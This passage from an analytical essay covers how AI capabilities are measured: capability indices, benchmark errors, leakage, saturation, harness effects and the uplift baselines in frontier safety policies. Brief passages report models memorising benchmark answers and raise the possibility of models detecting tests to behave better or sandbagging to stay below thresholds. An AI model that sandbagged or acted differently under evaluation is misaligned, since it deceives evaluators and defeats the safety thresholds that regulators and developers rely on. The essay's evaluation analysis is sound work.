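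Only the scores of new models on old benchmarks and of old models on new ones can distinguish the two versions. Many of these scores are close to 100% or 0%, where they provide little information. Epoch AI's current method also assumes that benchmarks' discriminations vary around a common value, which pulls unusual estimates toward that value when data are limited. If new benchmarks really do have higher discrimination, some of that difference could appear as progress.

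Epoch AI doesn't appear to have answered this objection directly. Its closest reply is *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which looked for a speed-up in four measures by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and testing how well each predicted later data. The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all sped up. A separate line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast, described all three best.

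The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up. This result deserves a lot of weight because a benchmark with a long, shallow curve can compare old and new models directly. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML is unusual because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't trained them for such conditions. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a speed-up hard to detect.

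The three measures that agree are less independent than they look. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, as Epoch AI points out, and companies can check answers in these areas automatically and train on the results. All three also join easier tasks to harder ones, so a difference in discrimination between METR's shortest and longer tasks could bend its trend as well.

The timing does not fit well with the simplest explanation, that reasoning models caused the faster trend. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, later than any date in the range that Epoch AI's resampling gave for the break in the ECI. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the change in METR's series to February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster trend. Epoch AI, however,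 put the break in METR's series in October.

There is good evidence that scores in coding and mathematics began to rise faster around 2024. The claim that AI ability in general began to grow almost twice as fast is much weaker, because it depends on the scale having equal intervals and on a fair mixture of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which summarises the paper behind the index, calls the work an early attempt and lists better detection of accelerations as future work. One useful step would be to run many more new models on old benchmarks with shallow curves, and many more old models on new ones.

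### Tying the scale to people

A scale built only from AI models has a reference population that changes every few months. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using the whole human population instead. They define the level of a question as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and B is a base estimated from data. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2.

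Because nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, Romero and colleagues used a language model to estimate how the whole world would perform. They took published results from school tests such as PISA, a set of open cognitive tests, the health study UK Biobank and a set of questions designed to test AI reliability. For each question, they gave the model the question, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate, and asked it to estimate the world's success rate. To check the method, they had the model predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. They report that the best versions had low errors and that the estimates mostly preserved the order of difficulty. But predicting the results of all the pupils in a study from those of some of them is much easier than predicting the results of the world's adults from those of pupils who sat a test in 2009.

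Romero and colleagues treat their levels as a ratio scale. The scale has a natural zero, at questions that everyone can answer, and each additional level makes success B times rarer. But these properties describe rarity among people, which is only one possible way to space out ability. If ability follows a bell curve, steps that are equal in levels can be unequal in standard deviations. Moving from the top tenth of people to the top hundredth takes about 1.05 standard deviations, while moving from the top ten-thousandth to the top hundred-thousandth takes only 0.55. The same questions could also fall in level as education improves.

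*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, instead adds people to Epoch AI's method as extra test-takers, in nine groups that range from average adults to committees of experts. The people and the AI models could not all be placed on one scale. Most people do almost perfectly on puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, and many AI models do the opposite. Because the puzzles are easier than the science questions for most people but harder for those models, a large case of differential item functioning, no single difficulty value for each benchmark can fit both.

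The Lab therefore scored every test-taker on four abilities, which it named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question-answering. In late August 2026, the best models scored above every human group on the science scale but below all the expert groups on fluid intelligence. The Lab cautions that the science benchmarks reward broad recall more than the ability to do research.

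Four scales need more data than one, and the Lab had only 6% of the possible scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the same calculation produced different sets of abilities. The Lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently, and this shifted some forecasts of when AI will overtake those groups by years. The assumption about model families is reasonable for filling in missing scores, but it means that a rising trend on these scales comes partly from the assumption itself.

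### What a threshold needs from a scale

An order-preserving change to the scale, such as stretching its upper half, leaves some claims true and makes others meaningless:

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 | A ranking |
| A new model is at least as capable as GPT-5 | A ranking |
| Progress nearly doubled in 2024 | Equal intervals |
| The gap between two companies is shrinking | Equal intervals |
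| One model is twice as capable as another | Equal intervals and a true zero |

A simple threshold needs only a ranking. A regulator could choose a reference model that testers have studied closely and require extra safeguards for any model at least as capable. Testers would run both models on the same benchmarks under the same conditions, so it wouldn't matter whether the reference model's ECI was 145 or 147 that month. The regulator could also add a margin without needing a scale with equal intervals, by choosing a weaker model as the point at which a developer has to start preparing.

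The ranking of models with close scores is still uncertain. In Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, with an interval of about 159 to 165, and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with an interval of about 159 to 166. A cautious rule would apply the safeguards unless a model was clearly below the reference. A reference model also can't mark a level of ability that no model has reached. To mark such a level, a regulator would need a set of tasks and evidence that success on them is associated with the ability to cause harm.

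Thresholds on the speed of progress require much more. Anthropic used its own version of the index to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview under its safety policy, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Globaia reports that METR's November 2026 assessment of whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic also included a trend measured with that version. A company that promises to act when the speed of progress doubles has to defend its choice of curve and benchmarks, because a different choice could make a doubling appear or disappear.

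Even a perfect ranking can measure the wrong ability for a given threshold. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, so a model built to design proteins or break into networks could fall below a threshold set on general ability. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index includes tests that the general one leaves out. For a threshold on cyberattack risk, a ranking on those tests is more useful than a finely divided scale of general ability.

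## What happens when a fixed benchmark wears out?

If evaluators could keep using one benchmark forever, they wouldn't need to join several into one scale. But a benchmark can wear out even if its tasks never change, because a score also depends on whether the scoring is right, what the model saw in training, how much room is left for scores to rise, and what software surrounds the model. Each of these has caused problems in a well-known benchmark.

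### Errors in the tasks

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. Epoch AI divides them into Tiers 1–3 and a much harder Tier 4, whose problems can take an expert weeks to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the figure was 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version of 12 June, which repaired 135 of the 350 problems and dropped 12.

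Epoch AI found that models ranked similarly on the new version but all scored higher. The change was large enough to move a model across a threshold. In Tier 4, Epoch AI repaired 12 of the 50 problems and dropped 7. Suppose a model had solved 27 of the original 50, or 54%, and failed all 19 faulty ones. On the corrected version it would score 27/43, or 63%, if it still failed the repaired problems, and 39/43, or 91%, if it solved them all. Either score would put it above a 60% threshold that it had not reached on the original version.

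Errors in coding tests can also raise scores. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model must make a change to a real software project, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 for review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject correct solutions. Others check so little that incomplete solutions pass.

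The scores should have looked suspicious. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so a model that solved only those would have scored 66%. A model scoring 80.3% passed about 587 tasks, at least 105 of them broken. Lenient tests don't explain all of these, because they were the fault engineers named most often in only about 69 tasks. Perhaps the engineers were too strict, or the models guessed the missing details. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, and the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

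### Leakage into training

OpenAI had itself recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark has 500 tasks based on fixes that programmers made to public Python projects. AI companies train their models on public code, so a model's training data may include both the problem and the solution.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose tasks that were difficult for a strong model, but the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

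The auditors noticed leakage when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that they considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that wasn't in the instructions. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the record score had risen by about the same amount over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

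To check other models, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the solutions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three tested models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

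Memorization breaks measurement invariance, and it is hard to correct for because the audit didn't establish how many tasks each model remembered or how much that raised its score.

Keeping tasks private reduces the problem, and Epoch AI can partly test whether it has worked. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Only Epoch AI has the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the ones it didn't, the opposite of what leakage would produce. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had and 42% of the ones it didn't. Epoch AI considers neither difference statistically significant. With only 20 problems, a score of 55% has a typical sampling error of 11 points, so this check could easily miss a small leak.

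### Saturation

AI models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems to solving nearly all of them in about fourteen months. In July 2025, Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, put the best score at 6.3%, or 3 of the 48 private problems. Most leading models scored zero. GPT-5 Pro later solved six, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of 41, and then solved the last problem that no AI had managed. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's Chinese-language article *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

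A saturated test still gives accurate scores, but they reveal very little about ability. Suppose that all the problems are equally hard and that success follows the logistic curve from item response theory. The typical error in a model's estimated ability is then about

1/√(n × p(1 − p))

where n is the number of problems and p is the share the model solves. With 41 problems, the error is 0.31 units for a model that solves half of them and about 1 unit for a model that solves 40. For a model that solves all 41, the estimate has no upper limit. It could be just good enough to solve them or far better. The same thing happens at the bottom, where the models that scored zero in July 2025 could have differed a great deal.

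Saturation matters little for a threshold set at 50%, because a model that scores 98% has clearly crossed it. Saturation becomes a problem when a regulator wants to set a second, higher threshold or measure how far the next model advances beyond Astra.

### Unspecified conditions

On the day OpenAI launched Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two sets of scores for it on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. This is a collection of simple games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each setting of how much the model reasons:

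| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of losing them. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

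ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, so the 99.9% result measures how well Astra does with those features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people, including TNW's own reporters, missed this distinction and compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%, still a large improvement.

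OpenAI had already argued in July that the standard conditions were misleading. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends testing with the changed settings because its products use them.

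OpenAI has a point that a common harness handicaps some models more than others, since a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness throws it away. But if each company chose its own conditions, a difference between two scores could come from the models or from the software. ARC Prize now reports and labels both results, which seems right because they serve different purposes. The common harness is better for ranking models, but the higher score is usually more relevant to a risk threshold because an attacker will use whatever works. Even that score may be too low, since someone can build a better harness after the test. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but it finished all the levels in a harness made by Nvidia.

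If nobody fixes the test conditions, a company can also choose its favourite result. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch announcement after publishing it, and that not all of the changes favoured Astra. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five runs will typically be about 3.5 points above the true average, even if the company conducts every run honestly. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggests that companies should have to say what changed whenever they revise a published score.

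### Aiming at the test

An AI company has strong reasons to care about a benchmark, whereas melting ice is unaffected by what a thermometer reads. This exposes benchmarks to Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable when people aim at it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, divides Goodhart's law into four effects that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified in 2018.

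Luck alone makes the top scores on a benchmark overstate how good the models are. Suppose that 70% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between models and 30% from chance. A model that scores 20 points above the mean is then expected to be only 14 points better than the mean, so anyone who picks the top scorer is partly picking the luckiest. A test can also rank ordinary models well but fail at the extremes, where a company has built a model specifically to maximise the score.

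A company can also break the link between a score and what it is meant to measure. If careful training makes models both safe and good at a safety test, the test is a useful sign of safety until someone finds a way to pass it without that training. The last effect is deliberate exploitation, for which the chapter's example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a rating of how open AI companies are. Scores jumped after its first edition, and the chapter attributes this to companies learning which disclosures counted.

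The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. It may instead do badly on purpose (sandbagging), which could keep a dangerous model below a capability threshold.

### What the remedies cost

Private tasks are the most obvious defence against leakage. OpenAI recommends paying experts to write them, as it did for its GDPval benchmark, though it says this takes a lot of resources. Privacy makes scores harder to check, because outsiders can't run the test or look for errors in it. FrontierMath was mostly private and still had errors in 42% of its problems. Privacy can also change how a model is tested. Epoch AI reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that, for data security, it tested one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers. Those servers failed so often that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems from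 Tiers 1–3, which made the score less precise than other models' scores.

Even when tasks are secret, their scores can reveal information about them. A company that submits hundreds of slightly different models can keep whichever changes raise the score. The Stanford chapter describes a defence, the Ladder algorithm, which publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a slightly random margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. This protects the tasks, but models that differ by less than the margin look identical. Secrecy also doesn't stop a company from training on similar tasks until its model is good at that kind of problem and little else.

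Replacing old tasks with new ones makes earlier leaks useless and can delay saturation. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which AI agents share a simulated house but know different things, so they have to tell each other what matters. An AI system writes new tasks using examples, most of which current models failed. A checker then gives every agent all the private information and discards any task the agents still can't do, which removes some impossible tasks.

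When a new task set replaces an old one, the same score no longer indicates the same ability. Juneja and colleagues gave a task writer 80% failed examples to make a standard set and 90% to make a hard set. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 17.5% of runs on the standard set and 3.3% on the hard set, while the older o3 went from 12.5% to 5%, reversing the order of the two models. The differences are small enough to be chance, but a reversal like this wouldn't be surprising, because GPT-5.4's failures helped guide the task writer and o3's didn't. Evaluators can link old and new sets statistically if enough models are tested on both.

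A benchmark can keep its name while version numbers record every change to it. When models began running out of tokens for reasoning on FrontierMath in November 2025, Epoch AI gave them ten times as many and assigned the benchmark a new version number. It re-ran only some recent, strong models. Two months later it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. It could re-grade the old answers to one, but for the other it re-ran only the models that had scored above 10%. This was a sensible way to save money, though some older scores still reflected the older test conditions. A complete correction would require re-running every old model, and companies don't keep all of them available.

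Retirement rules would state in advance when a benchmark stops counting. For example, evaluators could agree to retire one when two companies' models score above 90%, or when an audit finds faults in more than 5% of its tasks. Without such rules, a company whose model is about to cross a threshold could start looking for faults in the test because it would benefit from dropping it. There is no sign that OpenAI did this with SWE-bench, and its audits seem well founded. But it did drop one benchmark, recommend another, and then retract that recommendation too. A good rule would require the replacement to be audited before the switch, and both tests to be run on the same models for a while.

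The replacement will probably be a different kind of test. One newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* argues that new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four conveniences: using only text, being short, being easy to grade, and covering tasks on which experts outperform AI. If a scale continues through such a change, keeping its name is not enough to make the old and new scores comparable.

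Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give up the last of these. Their benchmark consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. There was no answer to leak when the benchmark began, and the checker doesn't rely on an answer key. Astra scored 3%. Every model gets the same problems and a budget of $300 per problem. But $300 buys more computation as prices fall, so a later model could score higher partly for that reason. And once someone publishes a proof, future models can train on it.

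### A threshold written as a score

A rule that requires safeguards at "70% on SWE-bench" omits most of what determines the score. It should at least specify the version, harness, budget, number of attempts and who runs the test. It should also specify what happens if the benchmark fails. Otherwise, if evaluators retire the test once models have become too good for it, the rule no longer has a usable threshold.

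It also matters whether an error raises or lowers a score. For a threshold on a dangerous ability, leaked answers and lenient tests raise scores and cause false alarms. Weak harnesses, sandbagging and tests that reject correct answers lower scores, so a dangerous model may escape notice. On a test of good behaviour, such as refusing to help with an attack, a high score is reassuring, so leakage is the more dangerous error. A regulator who knows which mistake is worse can decide in advance to treat a doubtful result as crossing the threshold.

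EU regulators face these choices too. Another Joint Research Centre study for the AI Act is about the role of safety benchmarks in evaluating systemic risk.

A threshold could instead describe the ability itself, as OpenAI's Critical level does, and list benchmarks only as the current evidence for it. Evaluators could then replace a worn-out test without rewriting the rule. But whoever picks the replacement would have more discretion, and a company that picks its own could choose one on which its model does badly. An outside body should therefore choose the new benchmark and test it on models whose abilities that body already knows well.

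## Compared with what is a model's added risk measured?

A threshold that describes an ability in words often depends on how much a model helps someone. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with some alternative, called the baseline. Until someone names the baseline, uplift has no value. Suppose that a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task depends on the help available:

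| Help available | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Textbooks | 2% |
| Internet search | 6% |
| Internet search and last year's best model | 9% |
| Internet search and the new model | 10% |

The new model makes success five times as likely as textbooks do, 1.7 times as likely as internet search alone, and 1.1 times as likely as last year's model. All three figures are correct, so someone who wanted to alarm people could quote the factor of five, and a company that wanted to release the model could quote 1.1.

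Marginal risk is the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI developers choose different baselines. Koessler and colleagues add that a threshold should express the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. In a country where heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year and sharks kill 20, a 5% increase means 5,000 more deaths from heart attacks and one more from shark attacks.

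### A trial with an internet-only control group

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training, but no instructions for the experiments.

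Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters companies use to catch dangerous requests.

Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). We can learn very little from this difference, because one more success in the LLM group would have almost erased it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% at the usual 5% significance level.

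The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. People with LLMs also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anywhere from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The estimate is weaker evidence than one from a planned analysis, because they chose the method after seeing how the trial had gone.

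Hong and colleagues measured what LLMs add to internet access. The control group could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and could read discussion forums. It could not post on forums or use email, messaging or LLMs. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. A control group with only textbooks would probably have done worse, which would have made the LLM group look better.

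Both groups in the trial had the same laboratory, time and web, so the comparison isolates the effect of LLMs, apart from chance. But the web will have changed when someone repeats the trial with newer models. It will probably contain more instructions written by AI, and search engines may build AI so deeply into their results that testers can't easily block it. New participants may also have learned some biology from chatbots before the trial.

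If internet users' success rate rose from 6% to 12% and LLM users' rate rose from 9% to 18%, uplift measured as the ratio of the two rates would stay at 1.5, even though novices with LLMs had become twice as likely to succeed.

Testers could detect this by adding a third group that uses one of the models from 2025. This group would link the trials as anchor items link two school tests. The participants would differ from those of 2025, but the model would be the same, provided someone had kept it running.

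### The baselines that companies name

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses 2021 as the baseline year for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". That baseline predates ChatGPT, which came out in 2022, so OpenAI can't argue that a new model is acceptable because it adds little to what earlier models could do.

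Hong's control group is close to this baseline but doesn't match it, because its participants had access to the 2025 web. If the web had become more helpful since 2021, the trial would understate uplift relative to OpenAI's baseline.

OpenAI uses a different year, 2024, for AI that speeds up AI research. A model meets the High threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked that year, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The High threshold for cybersecurity is a model that "removes existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, with no year given. If other tools have removed a bottleneck by 2027, it's unclear whether a new model that could also remove it would meet the threshold.

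One of OpenAI's criteria for deciding which risks to track mixes the two kinds of baseline. The harm must be one that people can't "currently" cause with existing tools, but OpenAI's example of existing tools is those available in 2021. The gap between "currently" and 2021 grows every year. These baselines may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a later baseline for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023". Anthropic's baseline therefore includes GPT-4, while OpenAI's does not. For known weapons, Anthropic asks whether AI can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but doesn't specify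 a baseline for comparison.

Anthropic has had more trouble defining a baseline for the speed of AI research. In February 2026 its threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explains that some readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April it clarified that it meant the rate at which AI capabilities improve. The distinction matters because doubling the amount of research doesn't necessarily double progress.

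Since July, the policy has compared progress with two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. To meet the threshold, progress must be, or look likely to become, twice as fast as both, and automation must plausibly explain much of the increase.

The two baselines can differ greatly. Suppose the fastest past rate was 10 points a year on some index, and progress without AI's help would now have slowed to 4. If the actual rate is still 10, AI has made progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the rate is only half the threshold of 20. Anthropic uses the past rate because a steady overall rate may just continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. This makes sense, but it means AI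 could account for most of Anthropic's progress without triggering the speed test. A separate test covers models that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost.

"Double" also needs a definition. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold increase in total. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) rather than the 18-fold increase from doubling nine. For capability scores, what counts as double depends on whether the scale has equal intervals. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

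### The EU's comparison with safe models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets companies that sign it compare a new model with one already judged safe. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip independent outside evaluation if it shows, partly through benchmark results, that its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already met the Code's requirements. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the company may be excused from publishing summaries of its safety documents.

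*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude Opus together with two smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus is safe, and it protects the smaller models in a similar way, it has little more to do for Sonnet and Haiku.

This baseline is stricter than "whatever is on the market", because a dangerous model can't serve as the reference. But small differences can add up over successive comparisons. Suppose a new model is exempt from full examination if it scores no more than 2 points above its reference on a test of dangerous knowledge. If each exempted model could become the reference for the next, the fifth could score 10 points higher than the model that evaluators fully examined. Comparing every new model with the fully examined one would prevent this.

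### How small increases add up

The same thing happens with risk when the baseline moves. Suppose that a company may release a model if it adds no more than 5% to the risk of the last one. After ten releases at the limit, the risk is

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

times what it was at the start. It has risen by about 63%, though every release passed. After fifteen releases it has more than doubled. This is a ratchet, because each new model raises the baseline for the next and nothing lowers it again. If the rule instead allowed a total increase of 20% over the original baseline, the fourth release would fail, since 1.05^4 is about 1.22.

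*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially. It especially opposes this baseline for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a "boiling frog" problem, in which risk rises undetected across the industry.

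Risk can ratchet up from one model to the next even when the release rule isn't lenient. Suppose a company refuses to release any model that performs significantly worse than its predecessor in a safety trial. A trial the size of Hong's would usually miss even a doubling of a novice's chance of success, so it would almost never detect a 5% increase. The company could honestly report "no significant increase" ten times in a row, even if each model raised that chance by 5%.

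Koessler and colleagues point out that it's often unclear whether the baseline includes a company's own earlier models or only its competitors'. If it includes the company's own models, each model the company releases can raise the baseline for its next one, even if competitors release nothing.

### When an equal model is already available

The best argument for a moving baseline is that withholding a model adds little safety when people can already get an equally capable one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument about open-weight models that only reproduce abilities available cheaply elsewhere. A fixed baseline can't account for these alternatives. Compared with the tools of 2021, a mediocre model released today might give a novice a lot of help, even though the novice could already download a better one. Withholding the mediocre model would inconvenience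 legitimate users and stop very few attackers.

The number of attacks that withholding a model prevents depends on more than the capability of its rivals. Suppose attackers would use the model for 100 attacks. If the company withholds it and they carry out 95 of those attacks with a rival model, withholding it prevents five. If the rival has much better safeguards and they manage only 40, it prevents 60. Equal benchmark scores therefore aren't enough to show that a release adds no risk. The rival also has to be about as easy to obtain and misuse.

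For open-weight models, a comparison made at release can also become outdated. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses DeepSeek's R1 to illustrate how further training can weaken a model's safeguards, and how better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get around them.

A deeper problem with adding up marginal risks is that the total can leave out harm that either model would cause on its own. Suppose that two companies have equally dangerous models, and that 100 people will die if either or both are available. Once one model is available, the other adds no deaths. Each company can then truthfully claim that withholding only its own model would save nobody, but withholding both would save 100 people. A moving baseline can therefore give the right answer for one company acting alone and the wrong one for a regulator who can restrict both.

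Companies might also include their competitors' unreleased models in the baseline. Koessler and colleagues worry that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release by its marginal risk relative to competitors, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the company lower for this. Anthropic used to promise to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise in 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

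Anthropic must still report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. If it relies partly on a marginal argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and protections compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's Board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

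OpenAI keeps its thresholds fixed but may relax the safeguards they require if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing the safeguards won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

The last condition is weak. If we could rate safeguards from 0 to 10 and the careless rival's were at 2, OpenAI could lower its own from 8 to 3 and still be more protective. The limit on overall risk would have to prevent this, but OpenAI would presumably measure the increase from a baseline that already included the risk added by the rival's release. A limit measured from before that release would be harder to weaken.

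### Where a baseline comes from

People can observe a baseline only while its conditions exist. Hong and colleagues could observe what novices did with the web of 2025 because they ran the trial in 2025. Records from 2021 show what attackers achieved with the tools of 2021, but against the defences of 2021. To measure how much risk AI adds today, an analyst needs to know what attackers would achieve with the tools of 2021 against today's defences, a combination that has never existed.

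A causal model can estimate the risk that LLMs add. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a harmful scenario into steps and estimates each one assuming no LLMs are used, based on historical rates, case studies and expert judgement. Analysts then estimate the same steps assuming LLMs are used, and the difference is the marginal risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small companies, using a Bayesian network to link the steps' probabilities.

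In a much simpler version with invented numbers, criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks a year. They break into 10% of their targets, succeed in locking the files of half of those, and cause an average loss of $200,000:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $10 million

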